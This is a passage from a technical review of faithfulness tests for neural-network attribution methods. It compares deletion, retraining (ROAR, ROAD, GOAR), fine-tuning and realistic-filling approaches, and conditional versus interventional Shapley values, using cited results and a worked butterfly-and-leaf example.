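Marginalising was often more than 10 points behind the best filler, which is surprising because it is the only one that inserts likely words. But the comparison was uneven. For the other four fillers, Hase and colleagues removed ten random selections of tokens from each text and took the majority prediction. They used only one selection for marginalising because it was so slow, which left no majority vote to correct its errors.

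### Training on masked text

Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training to make altered inputs familiar to the model. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. This raised accuracy on altered SNLI texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the fillers. On unaltered texts, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest drop, 1.46 points, was on Evidence Inference, a set of medical questions, while accuracy on FEVER, a fact-checking set, rose slightly.

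They then trained ten standard and ten mask-trained BERT models on each of the six datasets and tested eight ways of choosing important words on 500 texts per dataset. The table shows the results for one of them, random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best test score. Values are in percentage points, and higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

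| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, mask-trained | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, mask-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.36 | 84.63 | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| BoolQ | 55.78 | 31.62 | −0.58 | −2.51 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.81 | 26.48 | −17.05 | −12.69 |
| FEVER | 32.47 | 18.84 | −1.51 | −1.24 |
| MultiRC | 35.29 | 22.19 | −7.42 | −5.97 |
| SST-2 | 56.11 | 48.98 | −0.91 | 2.70 |

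Comprehensiveness was lower for the mask-trained models on all six datasets. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1, so good scores are easier to get from a standard model.

By their own objection, the mask-trained network is a different model. Training it to find the right label from a few words may have made it depend less on any particular word, in which case its lower comprehensiveness would be accurate.

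The sufficiency scores on SNLI support the first explanation. With only the best set of words that random search found, the mask-trained model was 15.38 points less confident than with the whole text, whereas the standard model was slightly more confident. If the mask-trained model were simply better at coping with missing words, it should have kept more of its confidence than the standard model did. The standard model's confidence in these unfamiliar fragments therefore looks unwarranted. On the other datasets, the change in sufficiency was much smaller.

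The ranking of the methods changed too. For sufficiency on SNLI, LIME moved from seventh place with the standard models to fourth with the mask-trained ones, and a gradient-based search dropped from sixth to last. Some neighbouring scores are so close that their exact order is uncertain.

In their follow-up, Brocki and Chung found a larger reordering with images. They trained networks on photographs with random pixels and small squares set to zero. They then measured the area between two deletion curves, one removing the least important pixels first and the other the most important. A larger area counts as better. On Food101, a set of food photographs, the score for integrated gradients rose from 11.6 to 67.7, moving it from second lowest to second highest of nine rankings. Squared SmoothGrad stayed almost the same, at 31.2 and 31.3. The training lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 81.5% for the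 Food101 network and from 76.2% to 74.7% for an ImageNet network.

The version of integrated gradients in this test keeps negative scores, which mark pixels that count against the class. Removing those pixels first should raise the class score. The score rose in the networks trained on masked images but not in the ordinary ones, where Brocki and Chung suspect that artifacts cancelled the rise. But the networks trained on masked images were tested with their own maps, so the experiment doesn't establish how accurate the ordinary networks' maps were.

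Both studies also trained on random masks, but the masks an attribution method produces are not random. Brocki and Chung expect their training to protect only against random alterations, not against ones designed to mislead the network. Hase and colleagues considered training on masks from real attribution maps, but this could require up to 1,000 times as many runs of the network. They cannot guarantee that their training removes the influence of the seed and the prior, and they did not measure that influence.

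### High scores by a different route

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, searched for masks that produce high insertion scores. Their method keeps the network fixed and adjusts five masks by gradient descent. Each mask keeps a set fraction of the image and is adjusted to make the class score as high as possible. The smaller masks lie inside the larger ones, and the average of the five is the attribution map.

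On ImageNet, these maps had an insertion area of 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50. The best of eleven existing methods reached 0.487 and 0.566. Under the standard interpretation of the test, the new maps were by far the most faithful, but they consisted of scattered fragments.

Zhang and McMillan then checked whether the network was producing the high score in the same way as its original prediction:

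1. Run the network on the unaltered photograph and look at the channels in its last block of features. Each channel responds to a particular kind of visual pattern.
2. Set to zero the channel whose loss lowers the class probability most. Repeat with the remaining channels until the probability has fallen by half.
3. Keep those channels at zero and run the insertion test again.
4. Divide the new insertion area by the original one. The result is called ρ.

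If the restored pixels act through the channels that supported the original prediction, then ρ, the share of the score that remains when those channels are switched off, should be low. For most existing methods, ρ was between 0.357 and 0.458 on the two networks. For the optimised maps, it was 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50. Switching off the same number of random channels left about 99.5% of the score for every method, so the lower values depend on which channels were switched off.

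Zhang and McMillan call it pathway rerouting when the selected pixels raise the class score, but mostly through features that contributed little to the original prediction.

When run on completely black images, the optimisation also produced the requested class for 92.8% to 100% of the targets on the convolutional networks, although a black image contains no evidence for any class. The alteration itself can therefore create the pattern that drives the prediction.

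A comparison of hidden activations was less decisive. On VGG16, the cosine similarity between activations during the insertion test and those on the original photograph was 0.344 for the optimised maps, where 1 means the same direction. It was even lower for integrated gradients, at 0.260, so low similarity alone isn't a sign of rerouting. The ordinary deletion test would also have given reason to suspect the optimised maps, because their deletion area on ImageNet was worse than that of all eleven existing methods.

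To prevent rerouting, Zhang and McMillan added a filter called ClipGrad, which blocks any optimisation step that would move a hidden activation further from its value on the original photograph. With the strictest two-sided version of ClipGrad, ρ fell to 0.360 and 0.422, and black images almost never produced the requested class. The insertion area also fell, to 0.512 and 0.590, only slightly above the scores of the best existing method.

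The ρ check has the same weakness as the deletion test, because setting a channel to zero can create an internal state that never occurs in normal use, as Zhang and McMillan acknowledge. When they used the channel's mean value instead, ρ could rise above 1, which is hard to interpret. A version for vision transformers did not separate the optimised maps (0.453) from two existing methods (0.462 and 0.467). The evidence for rerouting is strongest for the convolutional networks, where high ρ and the black-image results agree.

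### What "artifact" can still mean

The objection from Hase and colleagues means that we cannot call the output on an altered input unreal or mismeasured. The network does compute "crossword puzzle" and does give Zhang and McMillan's fragments a high score.

A result isn't necessarily an artifact just because the altered input is unlike the training data. The standard transformer that Jain and colleagues tested had not been trained on incomplete sets of tokens, but it still gave sensible labels when tokens were missing.

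Hase and colleagues would instead ask whether the output comes from what the model learned from data or from its random seed and prior. This criterion excludes too much, because a classifier's label for a butterfly on bare soil matters to its users even if only the seed determined it.

The word "artifact" can still describe what a tester infers from the output. In an invented example, one fixed network scores a butterfly 0.9 on a leaf, 0.8 on bare soil and 0.3 on a black patch. The deletion test measures a fall of 0.6. If the tester wants to know how much the network depends on the leaf being there, the answer is 0.1, and the other 0.5 is an artifact of the black patch.

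All three scores come from the same network, so this definition of an artifact doesn't require a second model trained on black patches. Brocki and Chung made this kind of comparison by filling the same pixels with noise and with an average colour, and Hase and colleagues did so by removing the same words in different ways.

Whether the 0.5 counts as an artifact depends on the question. For an engineer who wants to know how the network copes with a damaged camera sensor, the fall of 0.6 is the right answer. Even the score on bare soil may not show how the network reached its original prediction, because rerouting could occur there too. The practical obstacle to answering the question about the leaf is that a tester rarely has a photograph of the same butterfly on bare soil.

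## Does training on altered inputs solve the problem?

A tester who has no photograph of the butterfly on bare soil can train a network on pictures with parts missing, to try to make the black patch familiar to it. Hase and colleagues used random masks. An earlier and better-known test uses the attribution maps to choose which pixels to remove from the training images.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their test remove-and-retrain, or ROAR.

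1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
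4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
5. Run the whole procedure again with a random ranking and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

The new network is trained on images that contain the replacement colour, so the colour itself should no longer cause errors. If accuracy still falls, the removed pixels must have contained information about the label. Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should therefore lower accuracy more than removing pixels ranked at random.

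Hooker and colleagues measured the effect of retraining in a control experiment on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 labelled 76.68% of the unaltered photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information a network needs to find the label, but the first network could not use it.

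They also built a dataset in which they knew which features carried information about the label. Each example has 16 features, generated as

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where z, η and ε are random and the label is 1 if z > 0. The vector a is zero except in its first four places, so only four features contain any trace of z. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until all twelve had gone, which is 75% of the features.

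Hooker and colleagues conclude that ROAR exposes a completely incorrect ranking that looks good under the ordinary test. The formula allows another interpretation. All 16 features contain the noise η, which is usually much larger than the contribution from z. A least-squares model gives weight to the uninformative features because they help it estimate and subtract η. When a tester removes these features, the noise returns and the predictions get worse.

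So the original model did depend on those twelve features, and a map that gave them high scores would not be completely wrong about that model. After retraining, the new model cancels the noise using only the four informative features. ROAR correctly shows which features carry information about the label, but the original model used others as well.

Hooker and colleagues used ROAR to test 18 ways of ranking pixels on three photograph datasets, ImageNet, Food101 and Birdsnap (which contains photographs of birds). Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals as they travel back through the network) did no better than a random ranking. Removing random pixels generally lowered the retrained networks' accuracy more than removing the pixels these methods ranked highest, and the gap was widest at 90% removal. SmoothGrad also did no better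 than random. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean, did far better than random on all three datasets.

Without retraining, the three basic methods had all seemed to work. They may be poor methods, or the retraining may have introduced a new error into the test.

### A different network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the maps describe, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, they reason, either those inputs held no information the network could use, or the same information exists elsewhere in the image. They expect to detect such redundancy by removing more pixels until accuracy suddenly collapses.

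In the two-feature example, suppose the original model uses only the leaf (b), and an accurate map ranks b first. ROAR deletes b from every photograph and trains a new model. Accuracy stays at 100% because the new model can use the butterfly (o), which still matches the label. A wrong map that ranks o first gives the same result, because the new model can then use the leaf. With either map, accuracy falls to chance once both features are gone. These results show that o and b are redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

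ROAR does not use the original model after the tester has computed the maps. The tester trains the new networks only on altered images and their labels. If two different models had the same maps, ROAR would give those maps the same score for both, even if the maps were right about only one model.

A drop in accuracy can be misleading too. In a modified example, the butterfly always matches the label but the leaf does so in only 90% of photographs. A model that relies on the leaf alone is then 90% accurate. With the right map, ROAR deletes the leaf, and the retrained model is 100% accurate because it can use the butterfly. With the wrong map, ROAR deletes the butterfly, and the retrained model is only 90% accurate. ROAR ranks the wrong map higher because accuracy after retraining is lower.

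The reply from Hooker and colleagues assumes that the original network used the informative inputs well. This is plausible for most accurate networks but false for a network that has learned a poor shortcut, which is when a developer most needs an accurate attribution map.

Hooker and colleagues allow one exception, for models with a mechanism that selects features. Before retraining, the tester should mask the inputs that such a model is known to ignore. But for an ordinary network, the attribution map is meant to identify which inputs the network ignores.

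Reviewers differ on how much this matters. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of tests for explanations, retraining does not directly assess the original explanation of a particular input. Sarpong and Commey still consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests, because it controls for the shift between training and test data. Both judgements fit the example, in which ROAR removes the perturbation artifact by testing a retrained model instead of the original one.

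### Information in the shape of the mask

A retrained network can also learn from the outline of the removed pixels, a problem called mask leakage. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution map ranks the object's pixels first, so ROAR paints over the object. The retrained network can still classify every image correctly from the position of the painted region, so the good map receives the worst possible score.

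Rong and colleagues measure the effect with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount, in bits, that knowing A reveals about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the image after the tester has filled the gaps. We can count what x′ and M together reveal about C in two orders, starting with either the mask or the image:

I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M) = I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′)

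The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Rearranging gives

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is what the new network can learn about the class from the altered image, and it limits how accurate the network can be. Rong and colleagues name the three terms on the right:

- **Feature information**, I(C; x′ | M), is what the remaining pixels reveal once the mask is known. The test is meant to measure only this.
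- **Mask information**, I(C; M), is what the mask reveals by itself.
- **The mitigator**, I(C; M | x′), is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. It cancels some or all of the mask information.

If the two sides are equally common in the left-or-right example, the class carries 1 bit of information. After ROAR removes the object, the feature information is 0 and the mask information is 1. The mitigator is 0 because the fill colour makes the mask visible in the image. The total is therefore 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for 100% accuracy. If the filler left no trace of the removed region, the mitigator would be 1 and the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the network would have to guess.

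Rong and colleagues tested how much real masks reveal by training a ResNet-18 on masks alone, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second small network learned to identify pixels with the fixed fill colour, with an error rate close to zero. The mask information was therefore high and the mitigator low.

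Leakage could explain why gradient maps did worse than random in ROAR, because a mask from a gradient map may help the new network identify the class, while a random mask contains no information about it. The experiment with masks alone used CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show how large the effect was on ImageNet. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) also attributes most of the poor scores to the test, but traces them to an unrealistic assumption within it. The paper proposes a revised form of retraining and some variants that need less computation.

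### Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues reduce leakage by making the removed region harder to see. Their filler, noisy linear imputation, treats each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

pixel = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to 1. Where neighbouring pixels are missing, their equations depend on one another, so a program solves them together. The program then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averaging.

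They compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under different versions of the test. If the tests measure the quality of the attribution maps, they should rank the methods similarly whether the most important or the least important pixels are removed first. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
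|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues leave out retraining because it hardly changed the ranking once they used the new filler. They call the resulting test remove-and-debias, or ROAD. It took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR on the same hardware.

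ROAD also avoids the objection about testing a different network, because it runs the original one. However, that network is again given altered images, which it was not trained on. When a whole leaf is missing, averaging the surrounding pixels fills the gap with a smooth smear, not bare soil. ROAD's close agreement with retraining is some evidence that such smears have little effect on the ranking of methods for CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show how much of any particular score drop is an artifact.

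Consistent rankings can also be wrong. Changing the filler changed which methods ranked highest. Among the four versions of integrated gradients, the one with SmoothGrad had been worst in one removal order and best in the other. With the new filler it was best in both, while the versions with squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad came last. Those two had clearly performed best in the ROAR experiments of Hooker and colleagues, although on other datasets.

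### Better scores without better information

Another way to check ROAR is to alter the maps in a way that cannot tell us anything new about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, develop an argument that they first posted in 2023. They take an attribution map A and turn it into a new map A′, for example by blurring it, without using the network, the image or the label. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, the new map cannot contain more information about the network than the old one:

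I(Z; A′ | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Here X is the image and Z stands for the network and the attribution method. If A′ gets a better ROAR score than A, the improvement can't have come from added information about the network.

Song and colleagues prove that this can happen with two independent coin flips, where the label is the result of the first. The original map ranks either coin highest, depending on Z. When it ranks the second coin highest, ROAR removes that coin, and a retrained model can still predict the label from the first. If every map is replaced with one that always ranks the first coin highest, the new map is the same whatever the network does, so it contains no information about the network. But ROAR now always removes the coin that determines the label, and accuracy falls to 50%, the best score a map can get.

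They then tried blurring on CIFAR-10, on house numbers from the SVHN dataset and on bird photographs from CUB-200. With nine kinds of maps and three removal levels, this made 81 comparisons each for ROAR and ROAD. A Gaussian blur improved the average score in 76 comparisons under ROAR and 78 under ROAD, though some of the differences were small. Taking the highest value in each small neighbourhood of the map improved the average score in 74 comparisons under ROAR and 76 under ROAD. The results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, perhaps because its maps are already coarse.

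This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a blurred map may be more accurate. The average of ten noisy thermometer readings contains no more information than the ten readings, but it is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading is. Blurring could likewise remove noise from a map and make its ranking of the pixels more faithful without violating the data processing inequality.

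That explanation cannot apply to two other rankings that Song and colleagues tested on CUB-200, because neither uses the network. One removes random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives accuracy after retraining.

| Share of image removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
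| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

The rectangle is a far better attribution method by ROAR's standard, probably because a network can guess a scattered pixel from its neighbours but can't recover a whole missing region. The same effect may have raised the scores of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness along with its ROAR score.

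### Shifting the image instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, trace some of ROAR's problems to deletion itself, which removes either all of a pixel's information or none of it. When any one of several pixels is enough to identify the class, accuracy falls only after all of them have been deleted, so their order of deletion makes no difference.

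Park and colleagues demonstrate this on a dataset with 64 features, which average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 0.3. A single feature is enough to identify the class about 97% of the time. The gradient of a trained network is parallel to the difference between the two class averages, so they treat it as the correct map. They then mix it with increasing amounts of noise. ROAR and ROAD give the same results for the correct map and the noisy ones.

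Their alternative, GOAR, subtracts the whole attribution map from the image at increasing strengths, so every pixel changes in proportion to its score. The result may look unlike any real image, so they add slight noise and run a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to bring it closer to the data. They then retrain the classifier and count the images it has misclassified at any strength so far. On the 64-feature data, GOAR did separate the correct map from the noisy ones.

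The diffusion step is necessary because a subtracted map can reveal the class, as a mask can. When Park and colleagues left out this step, every attribution method did worse than a random map.

They also tested GOAR on tabular datasets where a logistic regression provides the right answer. On Adult, a census dataset, GOAR's results had a correlation of 0.97 with how well each method found the most important features, while ROAR's had a correlation of −0.75. On HELOC, a credit dataset, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.63.

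These comparisons favour gradients. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its weights, so a gradient map is correct by definition if the weights are taken as the right answer. GOAR also favours gradients because it treats a map as a direction in which to move the image, and a gradient is such a direction. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide up credit for an output, and a fair division need not be a good direction in which to move the image. Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable when the aim is to rank pixels.

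GOAR also retrains the classifier, so the objection about a different network still applies. In the two-feature example, subtracting b leaves a butterfly without a leaf. That combination never appears in the original photographs, so a diffusion model trained on them might restore the leaf or remove the butterfly. The tester would then no longer be testing b alone.

### Training once with random masks

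ROAR requires training a new set of networks for every attribution method. Later tests train one network on randomly masked inputs and use it to evaluate all the methods. Since random masks are unrelated to the class, the network can't learn to predict the class from their shape.

In the two-feature example, this training pushes every model towards max(o, b). Suppose a tester removes at most one feature from each training photograph and keeps the label. A photograph of a butterfly on a leaf becomes (1, 0) or (0, 1), both with label 1. A photograph with neither stays at (0, 0), with label 0. Of the four models, only max(o, b) fits all these examples, so a network that started as o, b or o·b would have to change its outputs to fit them.

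If the tester marks a removed feature with a grey patch that never occurs in natural photographs, the network can instead keep using the leaf alone on complete photographs and use the butterfly only when grey replaces the leaf. Its score then stays at 1 when the leaf is removed. A deletion test would therefore give the leaf no importance, even though the original prediction depended only on the leaf.

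**F-Fidelity.** Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, limit this kind of training and the test to the same amount of removal. They fine-tune the network on inputs that have lost up to a fraction β of their n features at random. To test a map, they take its s highest-ranked features and remove a random selection of them. The number removed is

min(α × s, β × n)

where α is the share of the top-ranked features that the tester would like to remove. With 1,000 features, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the test removes 50 of the top 100, but only 100 of the top 600. No test input loses more than the training inputs did.

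To check their test, Zheng and colleagues took a good attribution map and made worse versions by adding more and more noise. A sound test should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. The table shows how well four tests did this for a ResNet when they removed important pixels first. A value of −1 means the right order and 1 means the reverse. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes a random selection but does not fine-tune the network.

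| Images and maps | Ordinary deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the maps in almost the reverse of the correct order. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's failures to leakage and possibly to poor convergence in training. Leakage can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary deletion, which involves no retraining, also got the order mostly wrong.

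In the other three rows, R-Fidelity was already perfect, so removing fewer features at random was enough and the fine-tuning added nothing. The experiment tests only whether F-Fidelity distinguishes a map from noisier copies of itself. It doesn't show that the test identifies the better of two methods, or that the cleanest map accurately described the network.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, alter training images in exactly the same way as the test images. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the network with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. They then delete each patch in turn and record how far the network's output for the target class falls. An attribution method's in-domain single-deletion score is the rank correlation between these 16 falls and the total attribution in each patch, averaged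 over the ImageNet test images.

On a fine-tuned ResNet-50, the best general-purpose method, a version of integrated gradients, reached a correlation of only 0.25. BagNet-33, which classifies images from small regions and so produces its own attribution map, reached 0.797. But these correlations measure agreement with occlusion, as Ju and colleagues argued about deletion tests in general. For max(o, b), where no single deletion changes the output, the test could not rank the features.

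Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning could change what the network depends on, so they compared the networks before and after. The probability of the target class differed by an average of 0.049 between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The original ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps were also much more similar to the fine-tuned network's than to the VGG-16's. Accuracy on complete images rose from 76.12% to 76.92% after fine-tuning.

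These checks rule out a large change. However, they use complete images, on which models b and max(o, b) give identical outputs. The Grad-CAM comparison could detect such a change only if Grad-CAM is accurate. On images without their most damaging patch, accuracy rose from 41.94% to 53.97%. As with the mask-trained models of Hase and colleagues, the training may have removed an artifact or made the network rely less on any one part of the input.

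One way around this problem is to use the fine-tuned network for everything. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies this idea to RoBERTa. Fine-tuning on masked text brought inputs with missing words into the model's training distribution, as a statistical test confirmed, and did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. If developers deploy this model, the predictions, attribution maps and deletion tests all come from the same network. An auditor who receives a finished network cannot use this approach, because fine-tuning could remove the shortcut the auditor is looking for.

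## Does filling in realistic values solve the problem?

An auditor who cannot retrain a network can still choose what replaces the removed pixels. Even noisy linear imputation turns a missing leaf into a smear. If a program filled the gap with a believable background instead, the network would receive only ordinary photographs, and an unfamiliar patch could no longer explain a drop in the score. A vision transformer can run with patches left out, but realistic filling would also work for networks that need a complete image.

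### Painting over part of an image

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, look for the region that would change a classifier's output most if plausible content took its place. If r is a region and x∖r the rest of the image, the score for class c without r is an average over everything that could plausibly fill the gap:

F(x∖r) = average of F(x∖r, x̂ᵣ) over fillings x̂ᵣ drawn from p(xᵣ | x∖r)

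Nobody knows the distribution p(xᵣ | x∖r) for photographs, so they approximate it with CA-GAN, a generative network that completes images with missing parts. Their attribution method, FIDO, leaves the classifier unchanged and computes a map for one image in about a minute:

1. Give every pixel a probability of 0.5 of staying in the image.
2. Draw a batch of random masks from these probabilities.
3. For each mask, let the generator fill the removed pixels, using the pixels that remain as context.
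4. Run the classifier on the completed images and record the log-odds of the class, log p − log(1 − p).
5. Adjust the probabilities so that the log-odds rise while the number of retained pixels stays small.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 300 batches. The final probabilities are the attribution map.

Chang and colleagues also tried the reverse, searching for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the score. Those maps contained more stray pixels. Chang and colleagues suspect that lowering the score is too easy, because raising the score of any of the other 999 classes is enough.

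On 1,971 ImageNet photographs, CA-GAN produced maps with a smaller share outside the annotator's box than simpler fillers did, including blur, random colours and the average colour. This measure counts everything outside the box as an artifact, which would be wrong for a network that recognises butterflies by the leaf they sit on.

Chang and colleagues also ran a deletion test on 1,533 photographs, using CA-GAN to fill the deleted regions. FIDO with CA-GAN needed to delete the fewest pixels to lower the score by a given amount. They acknowledge that this test may favour the method that uses the same filler, an effect that Ju and colleagues later measured with text. But FIDO maps made with two other fillers that use the surrounding pixels also beat the maps made with blur or fixed colours, so an exact match with the test's filler can't explain the whole advantage.

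### Remove and reconstruct

Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, rebuild the whole input from a few selected parts. Their method, Double-sided Remove and Reconstruct or DoRaR, trains three networks around a fixed classifier. For handwritten digits it works as follows:

1. A selector network receives the image and chooses a set number of its 49 squares.
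2. Random pixel values from the training set replace the other squares. This noise makes the outline of the selection hard to recognise, which limits mask leakage.
3. A generator turns the result into a complete digit, and the classifier labels it.
4. Another generator does the same with the squares that the selector did not choose, while noise replaces the chosen ones.
5. Training adjusts both generators to reproduce the original image and the classifier's original output.
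6. Training adjusts the selector so that the chosen squares allow a good reconstruction and the remaining squares do not.

To test any other attribution method, Qin and colleagues train new generators for the squares it selects and report two accuracies. The classifier's accuracy should be high on digits rebuilt from the selected squares (a₁) and low on digits rebuilt from the rest (a₂).

They also built a dataset with known ground truth from recordings of 18 people's mouse movements. In half of the recordings, they replaced 16 consecutive points with four straight segments, and a classifier learned to detect the change with 99.78% accuracy. Each attribution method then selected 16 points, and the hit rate is the share of those points that fell in the altered stretch. The table compares five of the seven methods tested. Like DoRaR, VIBI and Real-X train a selector, but they judge its choices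 with a new classifier.

| Method | a₁, 24 squares of a digit | a₂, remaining 25 squares | Hit rate, mouse data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 83.20% | 76.46% | 21.01% |
| SmoothGrad | 71.28% | 82.12% | 79.20% |
| Real-X | 89.00% | 72.80% | 25.43% |
| VIBI | 89.60% | 40.11% | 0% |
| DoRaR | 89.10% | 13.03% | 76.51% |

DoRaR did well on both tests, but the two tests ranked the other methods differently. SmoothGrad had the worst scores of the seven methods on the digits but the highest hit rate on the mouse data. VIBI came closest to DoRaR on the digits but never selected an altered point in the mouse data. Because the datasets are different, these results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that a high a₁ and a low a₂ are weak evidence that a method has found the right features.

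The generators' training may explain part of this. They are trained to produce images that the classifier labels correctly, so a generator that can predict the digit from a few squares can produce a clear image of it for the classifier to label. Like accuracy after retraining in ROAR, a₁ measures how much information the selected squares hold about the label, which may differ from the information the classifier originally used. DoRaR also has an advantage in this comparison because its selector is trained on nearly the same objective as the test.

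### When the filler restores what the tester removed

In the two-feature example, every butterfly sits on a leaf. Suppose a tester removes the leaf from (1, 1) and fills the gap with a realistic background. The only realistic background for a butterfly in this collection is a leaf, so b is 1 again. The photograph has not changed, so all four models still return 1. The drop is 0 for each of them, including model b, which uses only the leaf.

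Removing the butterfly gives the same result. Once both features are removed, the filler has no context and draws a photograph at random. If half the photographs are (1, 1), the average score is ½. The deletion curve is therefore 1, 1, ½, with an area of 0.875, for every model and attribution map. DoRaR fails here too, because a generator can rebuild the photograph from either feature, so a₁ and a₂ are both 100% whichever feature the selector chooses.

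Shapley values computed with realistic fillers have the same problem. These are the values that Chen and colleagues call observational, more often known as conditional Shapley values. For all four models,

v(nothing) = ½, v(o) = 1, v(b) = 1, v(o and b) = 1

The feature added first contributes ½ and the other contributes 0, so each gets (½ + 0)/2 = ¼. The interventional version also averages over butterflies without leaves. The table gives both versions' scores for the input (1, 1), with o's score before b's.

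| Model | Interventional v(o) | Interventional v(b) | Interventional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o | 1 | ½ | ½, 0 | ¼, ¼ |
| b | ½ | 1 | 0, ½ | ¼, ¼ |
| o·b | ½ | ½ | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |
| max(o, b) | 1 | 1 | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |

The interventional scores identify o and b but, as with a fixed baseline, don't separate o·b from max(o, b). The values of v in the two middle columns do separate them. The conditional scores don't separate any of the four.

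A tester can compute conditional values from just a list of inputs and the model's outputs on them, so models whose outputs differ on the data can still get different scores. But the list for this collection has only two distinct rows, which are the same for all four models.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, prove a related result about conditional values. If a model's outputs equal the true probabilities of the label y, then v(S) equals p(y | x_S), the probability of the label given the known features, and the model no longer appears in the formula. They checked this on a survey of drug use by training 1,024 random forests, one for each subset of the ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature matched the conditional values of a single fixed forest. Frye and colleagues present this as a strength because the values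 show which features predict the label, but it is a weakness for a tester who wants to know which of those features the model uses.

### Conditional against interventional removal

The dispute began because Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) conditionally but, since that is hard to compute, approximated it by sampling the absent features independently of the known ones. Some researchers then tried to improve the approximation, while others argued that the definition itself was wrong.

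Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the approximation with an argument from causality. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers that someone enters into a program. A butterfly and a leaf may always occur together in the world, but a tester can enter b = 0 without changing o. Causal theory writes such an intervention as do(X = x), as opposed to merely observing that X equals x. Because the inputs of a program cause its output, the effect of fixing the features in S is

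E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[F(x_S, X_rest)]

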